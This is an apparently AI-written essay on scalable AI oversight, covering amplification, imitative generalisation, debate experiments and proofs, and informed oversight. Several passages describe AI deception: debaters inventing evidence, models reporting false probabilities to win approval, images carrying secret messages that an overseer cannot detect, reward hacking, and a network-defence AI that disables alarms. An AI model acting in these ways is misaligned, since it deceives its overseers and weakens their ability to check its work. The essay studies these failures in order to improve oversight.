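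Mutual information is the same in both directions, so a file and its fingerprint carry equal information about each other. It therefore can't express the predicament of someone who has only the fingerprint. The usable information defined by Xu and colleagues counts only what a limited reader can extract, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this measure depends on direction. Such a reader can work out the whole fingerprint from the file but can learn nothing about the file from the fingerprint. In a single case, a piece of evidence can even have negative value. If a model gives the correct answer a 50 percent chance before reading a document and a 25 percent chance afterward, the document was worth minus one bit to it.

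Xu and colleagues acknowledge that usable information doesn't add up the way ordinary information does. The proof that thinking can't add information relied on information adding up that way when it counted the same information in two different orders, so the proof doesn't carry over to usable information.

### Simulations and training runs

A simulation is a calculation that people run and watch as if it were an experiment. The program and its inputs determine the output, so an ideal reasoner would know the output without running the program. If the program simulates a metal bracket, how the simulated bracket behaves is a computation-limited question. How the real bracket behaves also depends on whether the program's equations match the metal, and running the program can't show that.

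In machine learning, a program often doesn't have to match anything outside the computer. Suppose an AI proposes a new training method, and the overseer wants to know whether it will produce a network that scores above 90 percent on a certain test. The code, the training data, the random seed and the test are all files on her disk, and together they determine the score. But researchers often can't predict such a score, so she has to use days or weeks of computing time to train the network and test it. Researchers call this an experiment, but it counts as deliberation under the definition used here.

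One way to sort such cases is to ask whether she could get the answer in a sealed room, with only the files and enough computers. She couldn't if the training method needs people to rate the network's outputs, or a robot to cross a real floor. Even a run inside the room isn't always exactly repeatable, because parallel chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Two runs from identical files may therefore end with slightly different networks.

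Training a model, like checking a proof, is useful even though it adds no information in the strict sense. Finzi and colleagues list this among three apparent paradoxes of information theory. Another is that the order of data makes no difference. An ideal reasoner could reassemble a 40-page proof from its shuffled sentences, but an ordinary reader would learn much less from the shuffled version.

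Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It leaves out whatever looks random to that observer, including the output of chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction becomes hopeless. The game of Go shows why the observer's limited computing power matters. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet programs have become stronger than any human by studying millions of games they played against themselves. An ideal reasoner could have worked out everything in those games from the rules, but a limited learner could still learn a great deal from them. Finzi and colleagues also give practical ways to estimate epiplexity, and find that the estimates track how well models perform after training on the data.

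### Whether a falling apple could reveal the laws of gravity

If existing evidence holds much more than people extract from it, a far better reasoner might need very few observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave this argument a famous form in a short story. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he wrote, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be a serious one. The argument runs as follows:

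1. The hard limit on learning from data is that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Thirty ideal bits can thus single out one hypothesis from a billion.
2. A few video frames contain millions of bits.
3. The basic laws of physics are short, in the sense that it doesn't take many bits to write them down.
4. A strong enough reasoner could come close to considering every hypothesis that a computer can represent, with a starting weight that halves for each additional bit needed to state it. This ideal is known as Solomonoff induction.
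5. Human scientists are nowhere near these limits, so the centuries they needed are a poor guide to what a better reasoner would need.

If a law takes 8,000 bits to state, it starts with a weight of around 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and about 8,000 bits of ideal evidence could make it the leading hypothesis. A single photograph can contain a thousand times as many bits. Better thinking can also replace data. Someone who eliminates only a quarter of the hypotheses with each observation needs about 72 observations to get from a billion hypotheses to one, while the ideal reasoner needs 30.

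The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Bits in a file help only if they bear on the question. If two laws give the same pixels the same probability, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged, however long the video is. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle, noting that a bit can't convey anything about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. The dispute is about how much a picture of an apple correlates with the laws of gravity.

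In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames of a video of a falling apple, but that the returns would then diminish quickly. If the apple turns slightly, the patterns on its skin shift in a way that suggests a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration. Frame 21 shows almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.

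Acceleration alone doesn't reveal its cause. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. If anything, two falling apples count against Newton's idea that masses attract each other, because they fall in parallel rather than toward each other. To save the idea, the AI would have to assume an object outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in it. The apples do attract each other, but if they weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, the force is about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between masses in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance, shielded from wind and vibration.

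titotal had also played a trick on readers. The post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and invites them to think about how an AI could derive general relativity from the two. Both pictures came from computer graphics projects whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. If a rendered apple and a real one can produce the same pixels, Mahran's lemma applies, and no procedure that sees only the pixels can tell which kind of gravity is at work.

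Defenders of the original claim can reasonably reply that, to a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory and would then start with a similar probability. But a constant downward pull is simpler than either and fits the frames equally well. A full hypothesis must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that description could be much longer than the laws.

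Much of the disagreement disappears if Yudkowsky meant only that the theory would be on the list of hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis to the list takes computation, but moving it above its rivals takes observations that the rivals predict less well. This reading fits his own story, in which astronomers receive a message of about four million bits from flickering stars. After years of study by the best minds on Earth, two rival theories remain, and scientists can choose between them only when the stars begin to flicker again, ten years after the first message.

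### Mercury and the eclipse

In the real history of general relativity, old evidence was enough to support the theory in one case but not in another. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun slowly moves forward. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), the figure titotal uses, and later astronomers corrected it to 43. Some astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet near the Sun, and others proposed that gravity doesn't weaken exactly with the square of the distance. Either idea could account for the excess if someone chose the right planet or exponent.

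In November 1915, Einstein derived the excess from his new theory:

advance per orbit = 6π*GM* / [*a*(1 − *e*²)*c*²]

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* is half the longest diameter of Mercury's orbit, *e* measures how elongated the orbit is, and *c* is the speed of light. The result is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers and physicists had already measured all of these quantities. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out, Einstein didn't adjust anything to make the number fit. About eight years of thought had turned an old measurement into strong support for a new theory.

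The theory also predicts that starlight passing close to the edge of the Sun bends by 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *R* is the Sun's radius. That comes to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. In 1911, working with an incomplete version of his ideas, Einstein had predicted only the Newtonian value. More thinking corrected his prediction by a factor of two, but the question also required observation, because nobody had measured the bending and existing data didn't logically exclude either value. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues observed the eclipse of 1919 to measure it, and the results favored the larger value.

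Einstein was confident before the eclipse, and an ideal reasoner might have been too, because general relativity had explained Mercury's orbit without adjustment, which was some reason to trust its prediction about starlight. How much to trust it depended partly on the reasoner's prior. That confidence was still an estimate of what a measurement would show, and the eclipse observations could have proved it wrong.

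An AI could in principle repeat the experiment of reasoning from old evidence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose that an expert committee choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system everything known before it but nothing discovered later. If the system made the same discovery, that would show that the old evidence had been enough to suggest it. Failure would show much less, because the system might not be clever enough.

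Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is the hard part. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model and others like it with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally seemed to lack information about events after their cutoff dates, but according to the paper, the test can't rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account that slipped into the training data. A system that appeared to derive general relativity could likewise be reproducing a leaked account of it.

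Physics today includes both kinds of work. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first appeared to solve nearly 90 percent of them. When the organizers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead found errors in several of those solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Correct answers cost under $3 each on average. All the problems were well-defined calculations, and the experts' mistakes were ones that more thinking can correct.

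By contrast, physicists need new observations to settle on a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile Einstein's theory with quantum mechanics. String theory and loop quantum gravity are both detailed candidates, and Science 2.0 notes that no experiment yet favors one of them. An AI could add a third candidate, perhaps a better one, but theorists already have competing ideas that fit the known results. As Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller write in UDN's *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?*, scientists will still need telescopes and particle accelerators to find out which ideas describe the real world.

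### Thought experiments

Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by imagining a person in a closed box who can't tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through space. If such thought experiments can reveal new facts about nature, an overseer could make some observations just by thinking, and the line between thinking and observing would be less clear than the definition suggests.

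The standard example comes from Galileo. If heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, as Aristotle's followers believed, then a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Because both can't be true, Galileo concluded, apparently without doing an experiment, that all bodies fall at the same speed.

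The philosopher James Robert Brown takes this at face value. He argues that in a few special cases, thought experiments let people grasp a law of nature directly, something like the way mathematicians, on some accounts, perceive facts about numbers. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, replies that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details. Its premises come from earlier experience, and its conclusion is only as reliable as those premises and its logic. He points out that thought experiments sometimes support opposite conclusions, and that people then have to find the faulty one by examining premises and logic, as they would with any argument.

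Galileo's case seems to favor Norton. The contradiction by itself shows only that the old rule can't be right as stated. To conclude that all bodies fall equally fast, Galileo also needs the premise that nothing except weight could affect a body's speed. That premise is false in air, where a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one of the same weight. Whether it holds in a vacuum is an empirical question, and people had to remove the air to answer it.

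On Norton's account, a thought experiment is deliberation. It can expose a contradiction or a forgotten consequence, but it can't reduce anyone's uncertainty further than her evidence allows. If Brown is right, there are exceptions, and an overseer might occasionally learn a law of nature by reflection alone. That still wouldn't help her with the bracket, because Brown's examples are simple, general laws, and nobody claims to learn this way how many loading cycles a new alloy will survive.

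## What amplification and debate can settle

One person doesn't have enough time to draw every conclusion that a long file supports. Amplification aims to supply the missing time. Suppose the overseer divides the bracket question among 100 AI assistants, each of them divides its share among 100 more, and each of those does the same again. The bottom layer then contains a million assistants.

Each assistant receives a written brief, writes briefs for the assistants below it, reads their replies and sends an answer back up:

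answer = *g*(brief, replies from below)

The brief at the top is the overseer's file, *E*, and all the other briefs derive from it. If we substitute each answer into the formula above it, layer by layer, the final verdict has the form *F*(*E*). *F* is enormous, but its only input, apart from any coin flips, is *E*. Mahran's lemma therefore applies to the whole tree just as it applies to one person, and two identical files get the same verdict no matter how many assistants take part.

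If all goes well, the assistants reduce the pessimistic overseer's expected loss on the bracket from 1.15 bits to the floor of 0.88, and a second million assistants wouldn't reduce it further. For the 40-page proof, the overseer could assign one assistant to each inference and reduce her loss to zero.

The tree can also do worse than one careful reader. If the overseer leaves the bracket's coating out of the brief on corrosion, every assistant below that brief works without that information. She can also give agreement among assistants too much weight. Suppose three assistants each study the whole file and report 70 percent. If she starts at 50 percent and treats the reports as independent measurements, she cubes the odds of 7 to 3 and arrives at 93 percent. But all three reports came from the same file, so together they justify only 70 percent. Her expected loss at 93 percent is 1.21 bits,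 which is more than the pessimist had before she asked anyone.

### Assistants who know or find something new

This argument assumes that the assistants have only their briefs. An assistant that can search the internet or the manufacturer's files may find a fact that was not in *E*. An assistant that can operate a microscope may report whether the metal's grain is sound, which in the earlier example lowered the floor from 0.88 bits to 0.47. Once the overseer has reached 70 percent, the assistant with the microscope can help her more than a million that only think. The others may still have been useful, because splitting up the question can reveal that the grain should be examined.

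A model may also have learned facts in training that the overseer doesn't know. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read, and that text might include fatigue tests of this alloy. If the assistant names the report, the overseer can read it and use the results as evidence. If the assistant only asserts that the alloy holds up well, she has to decide whether to believe it. Asking more copies of the same model doesn't help, because they all learned the same things in training. She also can't assume that an AI will tell her everything it knows, a problem Christiano has discussed under the name "inaccessible information".

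### Learning from data that nobody can read

Christiano proposed a partial solution in 2020 called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She argues that an overseer who lacks the model's knowledge may approve plans that look good but have seriously bad consequences. Training the model to answer questions honestly is not enough, because people can only check its answers to questions they can answer themselves.

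Suppose a laboratory archive holds 200,000 fatigue tests on other alloys. The overseer can't read them all, but she wants to use whatever they reveal about her bracket. Imitative generalisation would work as follows:

1. An AI proposes a hypothesis *z*, written so that people can read it, such as "fine-grained samples last longer".
2. People judge how plausible *z* is before looking at the archive. This gives a prior, P(*z*).
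3. For a sample of the tests, people read the test conditions *x* and use *z* to say how likely each possible result *y* is. This gives P(*y* | *x*, *z*).
4. A model learns to imitate those predictions and makes them for the rest of the archive.
5. The AI searches for the hypothesis with the highest total score, log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over all the tests.
6. People, or the model that imitates them, use the winning hypothesis to answer the question about the new bracket.

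The prior matters when the data fit more than one hypothesis. Suppose the laboratory that tested all the fine-grained samples also put blue labels on them. "Fine grain lasts" and "blue labels last" then predict every result in the archive equally well. A neural network trained directly on the archive might rely on the labels, and would then give a high rating to a coarse-grained bracket with a blue label. But people would consider the label hypothesis perhaps a thousand times less plausible, so a prior based on their judgment would favor the grain hypothesis. The hope is that this gives the answer a person would reach if she had learned from all 200,000 tests.

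If the overseer already had the archive on her disk, this is deliberation on a very large file, and the question was computation-limited to the extent that the archive answers it. If only the AI had seen the archive, the winning hypothesis gives her new information. In both cases, the hypothesis can contain no more information about the bracket than the archive does.

Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A hypothesis that captured everything a large model knows might contain more text than a library. It would be difficult to split among many readers because the plausibility of one part can depend on all the others, though people might be able to judge whether a small change makes the whole more or less plausible. A powerful search for high-scoring text could also find text that misleads its readers. *Notes on learning the prior* describes the idea as an instructive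 exercise but not a complete plan for alignment.

### Debates about a hidden story

Researchers have mostly tested debate in cases where the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long and hard comprehension questions with two possible answers each. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story. The judge had not, and usually began by giving each answer close to a 50 percent chance of being correct. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. The judge could end the debate at any time and incurred a small penalty for each extra round.

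The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. Debates revealed an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. In consultancies, a dishonest expert could often withhold a key passage because no opponent was there to quote it, and this contributed to 52 percent of the judges' mistakes. But when GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

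*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Each debater generated 16 versions of an argument and submitted the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies, while AI judges were right 76 percent and 54 percent of the time. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did.

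These gains depended on certified quotations. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, and they were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. Khan and colleagues note that without a way to verify evidence, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

The same problem can defeat a debate about the bracket. In one possible world the bracket lasts, the first debater truthfully describes a fatigue test that the alloy passed, and the second describes an invented test that it failed. In another world the bracket cracks, the second debater is telling the truth, and the first is lying. If each debater says the same thing in both worlds, the judge reads the same transcript and must reach the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. The judge may catch a liar who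 is careless or whose invented test contradicts something in the file. But if the liar avoids both mistakes, the judge gains nothing from evidence that the honest debater has but can't show.

### When the judge and the debaters have the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, running AI debates on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same material, and the judge was usually a weaker model.

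When only the debaters could see the article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. When judges and debaters had the same material, debate gave judges who were somewhat weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments, acknowledges in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the hidden story is only a proxy for greater expertise. He calls the lack of positive results on closed-book questions "a little bit disappointing".

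Debate can still help when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges programming problems and visual puzzles together with a stronger model's proposed solution. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. Compared with consultancy, debate raised a combined score for recognizing right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace through the program to confirm it. Because they tested only five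 pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy without giving anyone a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate made human judges more accurate, but consultancy didn't. The results for AI judges were mixed.

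| Experiment | Judge | Debaters' hidden material | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Story | about 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Story | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Story | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | None | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | None | 85% | 90% |
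| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85% | 79% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Some of the gain for people may have come from new information rather than from better reasoning, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. The debaters had no hidden text, but in training they had learned facts about airliners that most of the judges had never heard. The same uncertainty applies to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64 to 71 percent after a debate but fell from 63 to 56 percent after a consultancy.

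In all these experiments the judge only had to decide, but researchers have also begun to train models on the judge's verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge even as accuracy in mathematics improved.

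Few experiments cover questions that nobody involved can answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closest. It used subjective questions, so neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to consult, and it measured the models' opinions before they debated. The models argued more persuasively for what they already believed. If the same is true of missing facts, a debate about an untested alloy will tend to favor the debaters' prior guess. That guess may be good, but even a perfectly argued debate would leave the judge at the 70 percent that the file supports.

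### The human judgment oracle

The mathematical theory of debate makes much stronger claims than these experiments support. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge can verify a chain of reasoning by answering a small, fixed number of questions, however long the chain is. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step.

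In outline, the debate works by repeatedly halving the dispute. One debater claims that a million-step argument leads to "yes" and states what the argument has established by its halfway point. The opponent says which half contains a mistake. They divide that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge then consults the oracle, in practice a person, about that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than the argument itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

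The theorem guarantees that the verdict matches the result of the full argument with the oracle's answers filled in. If the disputed step is "this alloy can survive ten million loading cycles" and nobody has tested it, the person answering can only guess, and the debate reaches whatever conclusion follows from her guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly say that the guarantee covers solutions that people could verify by extremely extensive reflection.

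They also allow the oracle to include search results, sensor readings and other outside feedback, so one of the steps could in principle be a fatigue test. But the theory counts every answer as one step, whether it takes a second or ten years. The debaters also need the oracle's answers to construct their arguments. During training, they would predict those answers from what they have already learned, which works for familiar human judgments but not for the result of an untried test. After training, the proposed system uses no human feedback and accepts an answer unless the opposing AI points out a flaw.

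Later work keeps the oracle but changes the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives both debaters and the judge access to the same oracle, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one AI instead of two. Both papers aim to reduce the judge's effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this effort as the smallest number of bits of the debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that few are needed even for complex tasks.

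*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, including at least one false claim that neither side can find. An honest opponent who has to name the mistake then loses. Under the paper's rules, one AI, the prover, breaks up the question, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of them is wrong.

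This protection also excludes some correct arguments, because the protocol rejects any argument that is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim has a 99.9 percent probability, the conclusion has a 90 percent probability, but at 99 percent each it drops to 37 percent. The formal version of this sensitivity condition originally contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the mistake.

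In their main example, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. They narrow their dispute to whether a software library behaves as its documentation describes, and the reviewer objects that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person checks the version and settles the dispute without reading the rest of the program. The debate identified the deciding fact, but the person still had to observe it on the live system. With the bracket, the debaters might narrow the dispute just as well, to the alloy's fatigue strength, but the person would then need several weeks and a testing machine to measure it.

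### Checking a claim about data with a few samples

If someone has already done the testing, the overseer may not have to repeat all of it. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked how few resources a person needs to check what an untrusted party claims to have learned from data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) builds on their work, including the case where both parties can collect data but the checker collects much less. The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

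The simplest version needs no questioning. Suppose an AI has studied a million fatigue tests and offers a rule that predicts which brackets will pass, claiming that the rule is right 95 percent of the time. The overseer can pick brackets at random, test them and count how often the rule is right. To estimate its accuracy to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing by more, it is enough to test

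*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

brackets. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5 percent chance of missing it, that comes to 738, however many tests the AI used to find the rule.

Checking that no similar rule does much better is harder. The AI might offer a rule that is right 80 percent of the time and withhold one that is right 95 percent of the time, and measuring the first rule's accuracy won't reveal the better one. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that for some families of rules, a verifier who exchanges messages with the prover can check this too, with far fewer samples than she would need to find the best rule herself. For other families, checking takes almost as many samples as learning.

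The verifier needs some samples. Without any, she can't detect a dishonest prover who sends exactly the messages an honest one would send if the data were different. The general definition in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) therefore gives the verifier access to her own data, separate from the prover's.

Her samples must also come from the population the claim is about. If the manufacturer chooses which 738 brackets she tests, it can send her the best ones. If the claim is about how brackets will hold up in buildings over the next ten years, she can't randomly sample those years. She can test brackets under simulated loads, but then she has to judge how closely those loads resemble what tenants will hang from the brackets.

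## Ignorance the AI shares and facts only the AI knows

Suppose an AI has to choose between two actions. Action A yields 10 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise yields nothing, while action B always yields 5. The AI and its overseer both know this and nothing else about the two actions. The overseer rates A at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B at 5, so training rewards the AI for choosing A.

If A then fails, the overseer hasn't made a mistake. Four in ten such choices will fail, but an AI that always takes A averages 6, and nobody with the same information could do better. Whether A will succeed this time is an information-limited question for both of them, and their shared ignorance doesn't distort what the AI learns.

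Now suppose the AI alone learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt, which cuts A's chance of success to 10 percent. A is now worth 1 and B is still worth 5. The overseer still rates A at 6, so training rewards the AI for choosing A even though it knows A is much worse than B.

This can happen even if the overseer's 60 percent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the AI receives bad news of this kind in a third of cases, and in the rest receives good news that raises A's chance to 85 percent. A's chance still averages 60 percent. An AI that took A after good news and B after bad news would earn 7.33 on average, whereas an AI trained on the overseer's ratings takes A every time and averages 6.

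*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "informed oversight" for the principle that the overseer should know everything the AI knows. The paper notes that this would not prevent harm from side effects that neither the overseer nor the AI knew about. To prevent such harm, someone has to gather more information or rule out the risky action.

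Shared ignorance is harmless to training only if the overseer's ratings are the best her information allows. If she overrates some kinds of action by mistake, training will favor them even if the AI doesn't know that anything is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that this will happen with AI agents that do safety research, and that their remaining mistakes will mostly be ones reviewers are unlikely to catch, because developers optimize the agents against human review. Deliberation can help with those mistakes, but the overseer can't learn about the supplier by deliberating.

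### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano has discussed the condition for avoiding this problem under the name "adequate oversight". The overseer must be at least as well informed as the AI. To see why, let *K* be what the AI knows, *L* what the overseer knows, and *U*(*a*) the true value of action *a*. The overseer's rating *R*(*a*) is her best estimate of that value, E[*U*(*a*) | *L*]. The AI picks the action for which it expects the highest rating. If *L* includes everything in *K*, then

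E[*R*(*a*) | *K*] = E[ E[*U*(*a*) | *L*] | *K* ] = E[*U*(*a*) | *K*]

The second step uses the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of a better-informed person's estimates equals the less-informed person's own estimate. The AI therefore expects the highest rating for the action it believes is best. The step fails if the overseer hasn't heard about the bankruptcy, because for action A the left side is 6 and the right side is 1.

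*Abstract approval-direction* also calls for an overseer who knows nothing the AI doesn't. By this derivation, an overseer's extra knowledge makes her ratings noisier but does no harm on average. If she already knew how A would turn out, she would rate it 10 or 0, and an AI that gave A a 60 percent chance of turning out well would still expect a rating of 6.

The derivation assumes ideal reasoners. For real ones, *K* has to include the conclusions the AI has reached as well as the facts it has observed, and an overseer can lack some of those conclusions even if she reasons better than the AI. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates this with a sudoku. The AI finds a complete solution but hands over only part of it, and the overseer has to judge whether that part can be completed. She can solve the puzzle herself,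 but if it has many solutions, hers will probably not match the AI's. Both have the same grid, so the question is computation-limited, and only the AI has done the computation. The overseer is in the same position with one-way functions such as SHA-256.

The AI could settle the sudoku question by showing its complete solution. It has no similar remedy in Arbital's other example, where the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages but can't detect the messages. She has to give clean and tampered pictures the same score, so the AI gains nothing by leaving the messages out. A comment on the article points out that a short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but not that it contains none. The overseer therefore needs a way to get arguments against the AI's work, which the AI has no reason to volunteer.

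Christiano raised the possibility of adding a bonus to the AI's rating for how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out a problem when a good explanation would lower the rating. After the bankruptcy, an AI that takes A and keeps quiet gets a rating of 6, while one that takes B and explains why gets 5 plus the bonus. Any bonus above 1 would be enough here, but the overseer doesn't know how much the AI is hiding. According to the comment on Arbital, an AI rewarded this way will also start choosing actions that give it a lot to explain.

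The overseer could instead ask the AI for the probability that A will succeed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an AI that alone knows its action's chance of success, reports a probability, and benefits both from accurate reports and from approval. Suppose the AI loses the squared difference between the reported and true probabilities, and gains 0.2 if the overseer approves A. She should prefer A to B only when A's chance of success is above 50 percent. But if she approves A whenever the AI reports 50 percent or more, an AI that knows the chance is 10 percent will report 50 percent, because it loses 0.4² = 0.16 for the false report and gains 0.2 from the approval.

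If she requires a report of at least 95 percent, an AI that knows the chance is 10 percent reports it honestly, because reporting 95 would raise its expected penalty by 0.85² ≈ 0.72. An AI that knows the chance is 85 percent reports 95, because this raises its expected penalty by just 0.01. She makes the right decision both times, although the second report is false. To set the bar correctly, she has to know how much the AI values approval. To score the reports, she also has to find out afterward whether A would have worked.

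### An action that works for no known reason

Sometimes the AI can't explain its choice in terms anyone would understand. Christiano described this dilemma on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

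Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned Christiano about this dilemma in an online discussion. Dai first suggested that the overseer give a low rating to any action whose rationale she can't understand. That would limit the AI to her level, but amplification could raise her level later. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that much of human competence may depend on such actions. An AI that had to avoid them would fall behind less careful systems. By the time amplification allowed the overseer to understand one such action, more capable systems would be using others that were even harder to understand.

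Dai then asked why the AI couldn't supply its rationale as a hint. Christiano answered that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about what is wrong with an action, which leads to debate. Even debate might not help if the AI's knowledge consists of complicated patterns in its training data that no short hint can convey.

Dai's next proposal was to trust results. If an action has worked in the past, the overseer can see that it works and rate it highly without knowing why. He guessed that the AI's real advantage was its memory of past training, and suggested that the overseer should have access to the same data. Christiano gave three replies:

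1. If the overseer accepts "it worked" as a reason, the AI may still know of a harm that the visible results don't show.
2. It isn't clear what it would mean to accept only actions she understands. Every action has some consequences that she understands and others that she doesn't.
3. Having the training data doesn't guarantee that she can learn as much from it as the AI did. (Imitative generalisation is an attempt to solve this problem.)

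Christiano gave the example of an AI that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. Training searches for actions that lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, which include both stopping the attackers and disabling the alarms.

Dai objected that people run the same risk without any AI. A network engineer might try one defense after another, keep whichever leaves the alarm silent, and end up with one that merely broke the alarm. Christiano thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or searched through a very large number of options. But he agreed that people also rely on similar actions having gone well before. Anyone who reasons this way can be fooled, even if she rates the action before it happens.

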